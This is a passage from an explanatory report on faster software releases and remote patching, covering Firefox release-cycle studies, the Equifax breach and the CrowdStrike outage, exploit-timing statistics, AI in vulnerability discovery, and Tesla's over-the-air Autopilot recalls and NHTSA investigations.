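The total time from report to release was about the same under the fast and slow cycles. Engineers took a median of 11 days to assign and fix an issue under the fast cycle, down from 19, but the finished work then waited almost twice as long as before for release. The total time became much more predictable under the fast cycle, with a typical deviation from the median of 29 days instead of 154. The slow cycle was about as quick because Mozilla also issued small patch releases between the big ones,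 and these delivered fixes after a median of only 25 days.

An earlier study from the same group, *An empirical study of the integration time*, found that 98% of completed fixes and features in fast-cycle Firefox missed at least one release. In two projects with slow cycles, the share was between 34% and 60%. Much of the Firefox figure follows from the release process, because changes normally spend several six-week stages in testing and Mozilla releases at least one other version in the meantime. Urgent fixes could skip this wait.

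Khomh and colleagues found a backlog of crash bugs under rapid release. Almost every slow-release version had at least half of its reported crash bugs fixed, but no rapid-release version did. The engineers attributed the backlog to difficult bugs slipping to later versions and to a growing number of beta users sending in more reports than the team could sort.

### Security flaws in new and old code

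In *Moving Targets* (2014), Clark, Collis and colleagues tested whether more new code leads to more security flaws by comparing the fast-cycle Firefox with the slower edition for companies. Mozilla added an average of 290,000 lines of code to each fast version and about 4,700 to each update of the slow edition. Over the same period, researchers and users disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in the fast versions and 420 in the slow ones. All but 45 of the 465 affected both, so about 90% were in older code that the two editions shared.

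Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code. Mozilla may change a new feature again before attackers understand it well enough to exploit it. A company that chose the slower edition for safety therefore avoided few of the known flaws.

The comparison counts only flaws that someone found and disclosed. New code could contain many more that nobody had yet noticed, and it soon becomes old code. Disclosures across Firefox rose from an average of 22 every six weeks before the switch to 30 afterward. Most were in code from earlier versions, but some of that code had itself come from the fast cycle.

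Crashes are also unusually easy to study and repair. The user notices at once, the software can report the problem automatically, and restarting the browser usually undoes most of the harm. A fault that silently corrupted a file or exposed a password would not appear in the crash data. The finding that Firefox did not become more crash-prone is therefore weak evidence about a product whose rare failures injure people.

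The Firefox studies also can't show whether being able to patch lowers quality, because Mozilla could patch Firefox all along. It issued 22 patch releases for Firefox 3.6 alone.

### Faster releases and AI in 2026

Mozilla's two-week release cycle formalizes a pace it had already reached by patching. *Mozilla's Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) mentions that Firefox 152 needed up to six small releases between one major version and the next. In May, Meehan's *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (2026) had announced a plan to schedule them weekly. These small releases show how routine it has become to change a browser after release, though they don't necessarily each correct a mistake, since they can also carry finished features.

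Mozilla has also ended one of its older precautions, a period before each deadline when programmers were supposed to hold back risky changes (VanderMeulen, 2026, *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*). Many had treated it more strictly than Mozilla intended. At the same time, Mozilla adjusted the beta schedule to give its staff a better chance to judge each version before beta users received it.

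Microsoft says each Edge release will contain about half as much new material as before. If the total amount of new code stays the same, the total number of faults should too, but engineers will have fewer changes to search through when something breaks. Mason and Ravichandran make the same argument for Chrome and expect to keep it as stable as before, though they give no failure rates.

In a 2024 survey by DORA, a Google research program on software teams, teams that released several times a day reported that about 5% of their changes failed and needed urgent repair, compared with about 40% for teams that released less than once a month. Failure rates did not fall steadily as releases became more frequent, however. Teams releasing between daily and weekly reported 20%, twice the rate of those releasing between weekly and monthly. Good teams may also be able to release often because their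 software rarely breaks, so a bad team that released more often might not improve.

AI-written code seems to make releases less stable. DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability, and suggested that AI encourages programmers to submit larger changes, which are riskier. In 2025 it found that teams using more AI were now releasing faster, but still less stably. Both findings are correlations in what people reported about their own teams, and AI coding tools have improved a lot since. But they are consistent with the worry that AI has reduced the work of writing code more than the work of checking it.

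Mason and Ravichandran report that automated AI tools and bug reports from the public are increasing the number of patches Chrome has to deliver. Finding more flaws helps users if Google finds them first, but attackers can use similar tools. The protection that Clark and colleagues saw in new code depended on attackers needing weeks to understand it, and an AI system that can read 290,000 new lines in a few hours would remove most of that delay.

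## Security updates that came too late or did damage

In 2017 attackers stole the personal records of about 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit bureau, through a flaw for which a free patch had been available for two months. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million computers had crashed. In both cases a working fix was ready fairly quickly, but the harm came in the last part of the exposure window, before the fix had reached the machines that needed it.

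### Equifax

The flaw was in Apache Struts, a free toolkit that many companies use to build websites, and it let an outsider run commands on a company's server. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, released a fix on March 7, 2017, and the US government's computer emergency team publicized the flaw the next day. On March 10 somebody scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), which relies largely on what Equifax told the auditors. The scan found a vulnerable server behind the web page where people dispute errors in their credit reports. The intruders got in and checked that they could run commands, but took no data.

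The theft began on May 13, in what Equifax described as a separate incident, and went on for about 76 days. Equifax noticed it on July 29 and took the page offline the next day. Few large companies could have patched every server in the three days between the patch's release and the first break-in. But Equifax had 67 days after the release before it lost any data, and patching in that time would probably have prevented the theft.

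Equifax tried to patch the flaw. It sent the government's warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for this server never received it. A week after the flaw became public, the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed this server.

In the formula from Landolt and colleagues, damage is proportional to the share of unpatched systems. That works when a breach of one computer exposes only that computer's data. At Equifax, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords that let them move from the three databases connected to the dispute page to 48 others. A company that patches 99 of its 100 servers may therefore still have nearly all its data stolen.

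Installing the patch in June would have helped less than installing it in April. By June the attackers might have had other ways in, and no change to Equifax's servers could delete the copies they had already made. They took about 209,000 credit card numbers, which people can cancel, but also names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which people generally keep for life. Equifax struggled even to measure this irreversible harm. GAO describes how the company first counted 143 million affected Americans, then found another 2.5 million in a query it had thought returned nothing, and 2.4 million more in March 2018.

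Equifax could have limited the theft by noticing it sooner. It had a device to inspect network traffic for signs of attack, but the device could not read encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. When an administrator renewed the certificate, signs of the intrusion appeared.

Lenders give credit bureaus information about their borrowers, so most of the victims had never chosen to do business with Equifax and could not leave it for a competitor. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded that Equifax could have prevented the breach and that its security had not kept up with its aggressive growth, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018).

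### CrowdStrike

Companies install CrowdStrike's Falcon program on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of Falcon update. The company tested new versions of the program at length, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out small files of detection rules so that Falcon could recognize new kinds of attack. These files contained settings, not program code. CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers had less control over when they arrived.

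The file of July 19, 2024 contained rules for spotting misuse of a Windows feature that lets programs exchange messages. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces this mismatch to a version of Falcon from February. The mismatch did no harm until July because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

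An automatic checker should have caught the error, but its designers had also assumed that Falcon supplied 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature in March, and four earlier sets of rules had worked. The company relied on that record and released the new file without running a test that would have exposed the crash.

CrowdStrike was less careful with rule files, which it could send out in minutes, than with changes it made less often. Its reason was speed, since a rule that arrives late leaves customers open to a new attack. This difference in care is what one would expect if easy changes make a firm less cautious, but the need to keep up with attackers could explain it equally well.

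The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. In that time it crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*; Microsoft estimated 8.5 million. The rollback worked for any computer that came online after 05:27, but it did much less for those that had already crashed. Falcon starts early in the Windows boot process, so an affected computer could load the bad file and crash again before downloading the good one.

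CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but repairing the computers took about 10 days. Some recovered after a restart, especially on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. For many others, somebody had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might first have to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22, and by July 29 about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

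Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States, so the total loss must have been higher.

A staged rollout would have prevented most of the crashes, because the faulty file crashed computers almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same computers first and watched for crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now tests every rule file and releases each one in stages, pausing after each stage to look for problems. Customers can now choose when and where to install the files. The company also corrected the checker, made Falcon confirm that an item exists before trying to read it, and hired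 two outside firms to review its code.

### The race after a fix comes out

A customer can use this new control to wait a week and see whether an update crashes other people's computers. But delaying a security patch is dangerous, because attackers may use that week to work out the flaw from the patch. Condon, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, expects attackers to do this quickly, according to *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

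Three organizations publish figures on how quickly organizations fix software flaws or attackers exploit them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers how quickly organizations fix flaws on a US government list of those known to have been exploited. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the average time between a patch and the first attack, which is negative if the attack came first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives its latest figure, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier ones. VulnCheck measures the time from the day a flaw enters the public catalog to the first evidence of exploitation, as *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains.

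| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) | Verizon |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | Verizon |
| Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) | Help Net Security; Kutscher |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
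| Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |

Mandiant's average of −7 days and VulnCheck's median of 80 days can both be correct. A few flaws that spies used for months before anyone else knew about them can pull an average below zero but barely affect a median. The two organizations also start counting from different events and track different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's set includes many add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites.

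In the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck tracked were attacked on or before the day they were published. Fast patching could shorten those attacks but not prevent them all. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share was 23.6% in 2024. It rose in 2025 and then fell, so there is no clear trend. For the rest of the flaws, evidence of exploitation came after publication, so customers had at least some chance to patch first.

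A rough calculation shows how good that chance is. Suppose that each day the same fraction of the remaining systems gets the fix, and that half have it after 43 days. Then

share still exposed after t days = 0.5^(t/43)

At this pace of patching, 28% of systems are still exposed after 80 days and 14% after 120. The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 therefore doubles the share of systems that are open to attack when a typical exploited flaw is first used. The formula understates exposure because it assumes that everyone eventually installs the fix.

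Some attacks come much sooner than the median. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found evidence that about 200 flaws had been exploited within 31 days of publication. After 31 days, 61% of systems would still be exposed in this calculation. Garrity reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. At the current pace, 95% of systems would still be unpatched by then.

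A patch can also come out after attacks have begun and still leave many organizations exposed to new attackers. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, before Microsoft released patches in July 2025, according to Help Net Security. At least three more did so afterward. The later groups may have learned about the flaw from news of the first attacks rather than from the patches, but either way they found organizations that had not installed them.

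In 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw. This method overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

### How AI affects both sides

Vendors and attackers can both use AI to find flaws in software. A vendor that finds a flaw first can write a patch before anyone attacks. But every patch starts another race, between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the fix, and so far finding flaws with AI has been easier than getting the fixes installed.

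Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to the Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to entries in the public catalog by July 2026. More than 150 had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without any public update. These figures suggest that checking and publishing had fallen well behind discovery. The remaining findings were not necessarily left unrepaired, since a finding is not always a serious flaw and a vendor may fix one without publishing an entry.

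People who maintain software also have to sort through more reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links this backlog to the closure of programs that collected reports of flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used free tool. AI can help write patches as well as find flaws, but it helps less when a company, like Equifax, has lost track of who looks after a server.

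Attackers use AI too. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had sought AI help with 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the malicious software that attackers developed with AI help used rare or new techniques. Mandiant did not attribute 2025's breaches directly to AI. Both studies mostly describe 2025, but AI systems have become much better at finding flaws since then.

The public catalog of software flaws grew 45% faster in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity says were found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. He concludes that people had exaggerated the danger, but warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months later. An organization that can't install every patch can still protect itself fairly well if it correctly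 guesses which few flaws attackers will use.

### Who is at fault when a patch fails

Patching is arguably not to blame for these failures. Equifax had a free fix and failed to install it, and CrowdStrike skipped a precaution that it already took with its main program. Without patches, the Struts flaw would have stayed open at every company that used the software. Neither case shows a firm releasing a product early because it could repair it later. Struts is free software from a nonprofit, and CrowdStrike was updating a product that its customers already had.

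But a firm that plans to fix a product later depends on its customers to install the fix, and their failures to do so are predictable. Verizon's figures come from more than 13,000 organizations, too many for an unusually careless year to be the explanation. According to CyberScoop, the study's explanation is that organizations often have more flaws to patch than they have time for. The median organization had 11 of the listed flaws to fix in the previous year's data and about 50% more in the latest. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders who are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His employer, Qualys, sells tools for managing patches, but it also supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of how organizations had dealt with these flaws.

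Vendors are partly responsible for the shortage of time. Suppose a hospital's technicians can install 10 urgent patches a month, but its vendors send 15. After a year, 60 patches are waiting, and if the technicians install them in the order they arrive, a new one waits six months. Each extra patch delays everything behind it by three days. The vendor that sent it pays nothing for that delay, so its private cost of shipping a flaw is lower than the social cost, even if it writes the patch promptly and compensates its own victims. No single vendor could have caused the backlog, and each could reasonably blame the hospital for being slow.

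Automatic installation would remove much of this work. But an update that stops a critical system can do as much damage as an attack, so the hospital would have to trust each vendor to test its patches and release them in stages.

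## Tesla's over-the-air recalls

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because drivers were misusing Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. By the end of March, about 90% of the cars had received the fix without a workshop visit. Slow installation of a patch caused much of the harm at Equifax, but Tesla has largely solved that problem. Its recalls show that even when nearly every car gets the patch, people may die for years before the company and the regulator agree that there is a defect, and the patch may not remove it.

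### Why a safety update is still a recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot because Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) counts 12 such crashes. In late September Tesla sent out an update without filing a recall. The update helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change speed.

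In an October 12 letter, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any carmaker using an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. The deadline is five working days after the carmaker knew, or should have known, about the defect.

The agency asked which crashes had led Tesla to write the update, and whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. These questions were awkward for Tesla because each crash the update would have prevented would strengthen the case that the old software was defective. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, why not. A company that failed to answer could owe up to $22,992 a day, with a maximum of about $115 million.

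Under the rules in NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a carmaker must mail recall letters to owners within 60 days of filing the recall, even if it makes the repair remotely. It must also report how many cars it has repaired, quarterly for two years and then annually for three more.

The mailed letter is useful even after the fix has gone out, because it tells owners that their car had a safety defect, which they might not gather from a routine update. Tesla began mailing its letters about Autopilot on February 10, 2024, 60 days after it filed the recall, and by then it had been sending out the fix since December. Outsiders can see from the quarterly figures how many cars still lack the fix, and NHTSA can open a "recall query" to find out whether the fix works.

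The rule also affects the incentive to release early, because lost sales deter a firm only if buyers hear about its faults. If a quiet update were enough, a carmaker could fix one dangerous fault after another without leaving a public record. The recall notice means that the firm still bears some of the cost of shipping a fault, even when the repair itself costs almost nothing.

However, the number of cars a company has recalled is a poor measure of how carefully it builds them, because NHTSA does not rank recalls by severity. A recall of 2 million cars may concern a deadly air bag or a misprinted tire-pressure label.

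### How many cars get the fix

NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of cars repaired by the number recalled, excluding cars that owners have scrapped or exported or that the carmaker can't reach. For recalls that the major carmakers issued between 2018 and 2022, the rate averaged 62.1% by the fifth quarterly report.

Tesla's remote repairs do far better. The table compares that average with three Tesla recalls: one for Autopilot, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026); one for software that could miss an unlatched hood, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026); and one for an air bag that could tear as it inflated, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026).

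| Recall | Cars | Remedy | First report | Fifth report | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | Over the air | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% (end of 2025) |
| Unlatched hood | 1,849,638 | Over the air | – | 98.9% | 99.3% (mid-2026) |
| Torn air bag | 487 | Workshop | 25.1% | 69.8% | 74.9% (mid-2026) |
| Major carmakers, 2018–2022 | – | All kinds | – | 62.1% | – |

At the fifth report on the Autopilot recall, about 32,000 cars still lacked the fix. If the recall had gone only as well as the average, the number would have been about 770,000.

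NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing recalls, because parts shortages and the age of the cars affect completion rates. The air bag recall also covered very few cars. But the same company ran all three Tesla recalls at around the same time, and the Autopilot recall included cars from as far back as 2012, even though owners of older cars are usually the hardest to bring in for repairs. Most of the gap between 70% and 98% probably comes from sparing owners a service visit.

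GAO reports that NHTSA officials are seeing more recalls that carmakers can fix over the air. Yet NHTSA includes every recall with a remote remedy among the "high-risk" ones it watches most closely, alongside those involving air bags. It can't check the figures that carmakers send in. Those figures count only installations, so they don't show whether a patch works, even if it reaches 99% of cars.

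### Unexpected braking

In two recent cases Tesla changed its software while NHTSA was investigating, and the agency closed the case without asking for a recall.

In one case, cars braked with nothing ahead of them while cruise control or Autopilot was on. A car at highway speed would lose 10 to 20 mph within a few seconds, often on a sunny day when there were shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, reports 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 16, 2022, when the agency opened an investigation into 695,000 cars. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data fitted a design change from mid-2021, when the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

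Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Drivers reported 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it. It had found no collisions, and drivers could usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

The updates probably helped, but complaints could also have fallen for other reasons. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around public events, such as an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories. When the news coverage faded, people with the same problem may have stopped reporting it. Others may have turned the feature off or got used to it. Tesla also kept changing the software for four years, so a later update may have caused the drop.

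The timing of the complaints is also inconclusive. If the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 of the 1,182 that NHTSA received arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023. This suggests that the two updates did not end the problem quickly, but the publicity may instead have prompted complaints from people whose cars had braked months before.

A better measure would be the number of false slowdowns per mile driven, before and after each update. Tesla was well placed to supply it, since it had received more than 20 times as many reports as NHTSA. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked for the speed and braking force in 148 clips that reviewers had classed as false slowdowns. But it cited low hazard, rather than evidence that Tesla had fixed the fault, as its reason for closing the case, and added that closing it did not mean there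 was no defect.

### Smart Summon

The other case concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone app to move their car across a parking lot while they stand nearby. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars with the feature. Nobody was hurt, and less than 1% of the millions of uses led to an incident.

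NHTSA opened the case on January 6, 2025, and Tesla sent out two updates nine days later. It sent three more by February 6 and a sixth in November. Four of the six helped the car recognize when snow or condensation was blocking its cameras, one improved its response to moving gates, and the last helped it detect objects in general.

The benefit of these updates is hard to measure. NHTSA traced only two of the crashes to blocked cameras, which four of the updates addressed. In most of the others, the car and its owner both failed to notice a gate, a short post or a parked car, often because the app did not show the whole area around the vehicle. The updates on gates and objects may have prevented more crashes, but NHTSA published no yearly counts, so whether crashes declined is unclear. NHTSA closed the case on April 3, 2026, because the incidents were rare and minor.

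Smart Summon is close to the best case for shipping first and patching later. The harm was almost all damage to cars and gates, which can be repaired, and real parking lots contain more odd obstacles than a test track. Even in this case, some of the damage fell on people who had merely parked next to a Tesla. When the investigation opened, Tesla had also not reported any of the crashes under the federal order that covers automated driving systems, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*.

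### The crashes behind the Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary. The recall was about how well Tesla made sure drivers did so.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The remaining 467 crashes involved 14 deaths and 54 injuries.

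In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. All 14 deaths were in this group. In another 145, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road. In the remaining 111, the driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows that many drivers were paying little attention. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, or about 500 feet away at 70 mph. In 19, the driver would have had more than ten seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before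 impact or not at all.

These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks. In March 2023 a Model Y in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. The child was airlifted to the hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA concluded that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015 and filed the recall on December 12, 2023, so the earliest users were exposed to the problem for more than eight years. Remote repair shortened only the last stage of that period, which was getting the fix to the cars. A workshop recall might have taken another year or two to reach most of them. But all 14 deaths came before the update, while Tesla and NHTSA were still noticing the problem or deciding what to do about it.

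Tesla's cars can send it data after a crash, so it probably learned more about faults than its rivals, most of which waited for customers to file claims. But a car can send this data only if it has a signal and its antenna survives. Tesla also mostly gets data only on crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that air bags inflate in 18% of the crashes that police report. The agency knew of Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed.

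### What the update changed

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists along with the agency's doubts about them.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that they have turned off the steering | An optional setting that turns off steering and cruise control together |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
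| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers keep ignoring warnings | A one-week ban after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen (Models 3 and Y only) |

The optional setting dealt with the accidental shutdowns behind 111 of the crashes. When it is on, a tug on the wheel cancels cruise control as well as automatic steering, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice the change. But in cars Tesla had already sold, the setting was off until the owner found it in a menu and turned it on. Owners could also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving.

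None of the five parts directly addressed the loss of grip on wet roads, which accounted for nearly a third of the crashes. Tesla released separate updates for that problem and for collisions in high-speed turn lanes. It left both updates out of the recall, although NHTSA had raised these problems before Tesla filed it. As with the emergency lights in 2021, Tesla was correcting possible safety defects without calling them defects.

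### Whether the update worked

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened a new one into the recall remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the new investigation, cites as one reason 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved loss of traction and five involved accidental shutdowns, so all three kinds of crash still happened after the update.

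The recall may still have made these crashes rarer. NHTSA counted 216 in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, and 20 in four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. The drop may overstate the improvement because the later count was preliminary and left out cars without the fix, and some crash reports may not have arrived yet. Drivers may also have been using Autopilot less.

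Testers at NHTSA's research center covered the camera that watches the driver and compared the old and new software. They could find no difference in when the warnings began, so the update does not seem to have given drivers with a covered camera an earlier warning. The test does not show whether it did so for drivers whose camera was working.

To find out whether the fix had reduced crashes per mile, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles that owners had driven each week with and without Autopilot, and with and without the fix. Tesla asked the agency to keep its entire first response secret, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024), so there is no public version.

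Tesla says publicly that the driver remains responsible. Michigan Public's *US seeks information from Tesla* reports that the company tells owners Autopilot can't drive the car itself, despite the name, and that they must always be ready to step in. In the recall filing, Tesla accepted only that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, though these usually include only crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device.

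Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with" (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). He doubted Tesla had done much analysis to show that the changes would improve safety, and warned that other carmakers would start sending out inadequate fixes if NHTSA did not respond forcefully.

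His criticism of Tesla's motives is hard to check while the company's answers are secret, but the incentive he describes is real. At $150 a car, the price in the earlier worked example, a workshop repair of 2 million cars would cost about $300 million, and a failed repair would mean paying that again. That gives a carmaker a strong reason to get the remedy right the first time. A second remote repair costs very little, so a carmaker is also tempted to release the remedy early and fix it later. The low cost also lets a carmaker improve a weak remedy quickly. Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the new attention checks after the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why and what effect this had.

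Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said that once a system takes over the steering, drivers have so little to do that their minds wander, even with their eyes on the road, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, better warnings can reduce the danger but not remove it. Safety experts told Krisher that NHTSA could instead require Tesla to limit where Autopilot works. That too would take only a software update, but it would remove something that customers had paid for.

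The recall query appears to still be open more than two and a half years after it began. NHTSA has not published a closing document or announced a finding on whether the remedy was adequate.

### Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, steers through city streets, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, but Tesla still requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA's count of 467 Autopilot crashes excludes another 75, one of them fatal, in cars using the test version of Full Self-Driving.

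NHTSA has two main investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. One began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By then it involved nine crashes and one death. NHTSA is concerned that the system does not warn drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras.

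The other investigation began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or turning into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither solved the problem nor admitted that it existed. Tesla updated the software the same week the investigation opened.

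Tesla sent out the emergency-light update about a month after NHTSA began investigating, a braking update in the same month, and the first Smart Summon updates within nine days. Remote repair may let Tesla respond to a regulator faster than any carmaker could before. Or the company may wait for a regulator to take an interest before it fixes problems it already knows about. Determining which is true would require knowing when Tesla's engineers started work on each update, which the public documents on these cases do not show.

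In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* identified three more deadly crashes in federal records in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. The government redacts parts of these records, which limits what anyone can learn about the causes. NHTSA is also considering a petition that claims Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of these cars at about 1,000 and notes that the petitioner sent video links as support. The robotaxis have no driver to supervise them, so Tesla could not blame such a fault on misuse.

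### Faults that software cannot repair

In August 2026 Tesla announced a recall of about 2.98 million cars in China because their doors might be hard to open after a crash. *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that it was the largest car recall in the country's history. The remedy was labels and a software update.

Software can change how an electric door works while it has power. If a crash cuts the power, someone has to find and pull a mechanical release, and no update can add a release or move it to a better place. A label can help passengers find the release, but it helps less if they are unconscious or if a rescuer outside can't reach it. Someone also has to stick the label on the car, so that part of the remedy can't be delivered over the air.

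Other faults require a physical repair. Tesla had to bring cars into workshops in the United States to fix their headlights, and a software update cannot repair a torn air bag. After a year and a half, a quarter of the cars in the air bag recall still had the original part.

Hardware also limits what a patch can do about faults that look like software problems. Tesla could not install a missing camera remotely, so the threshold for Autopilot's one-week ban depended on whether the car had a camera facing the driver. An update could not make a car's cameras see through fog either, but it could make the car detect that fog is blocking them and hand control back to the driver.

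This gives a carmaker a reason to prefer a software remedy even when new hardware would work better. Suppose an update would prevent half of the injuries in the cars that receive it, at almost no cost, and a new part would prevent 95% of them at $150 a car. A company that pays for only a quarter of the harm may well choose the update. It could report that 99% of its cars had received the remedy, while a competitor that fitted the better part might reach only 70%. The competitor's recall would still prevent about two thirds of all injuries, compared with about half for the update.

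### Rivalry or habit

None of this shows that competition made Tesla release its systems early. Tesla might have done so even without rivals, because its engineers were used to changing software after release and could do it cheaply.

Some evidence suggests that Tesla was under commercial pressure. When it launched Autopilot in 2015, Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold systems that kept a car in its lane, according to the Associated Press (2023). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted Autopilot as more advanced because it could also change lanes on its own. In August 2021, days after NHTSA opened its investigation, Musk announced that Full Self-Driving would go to all owners the following month. He has also said Tesla's long-term value depends largely on autonomous driving, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

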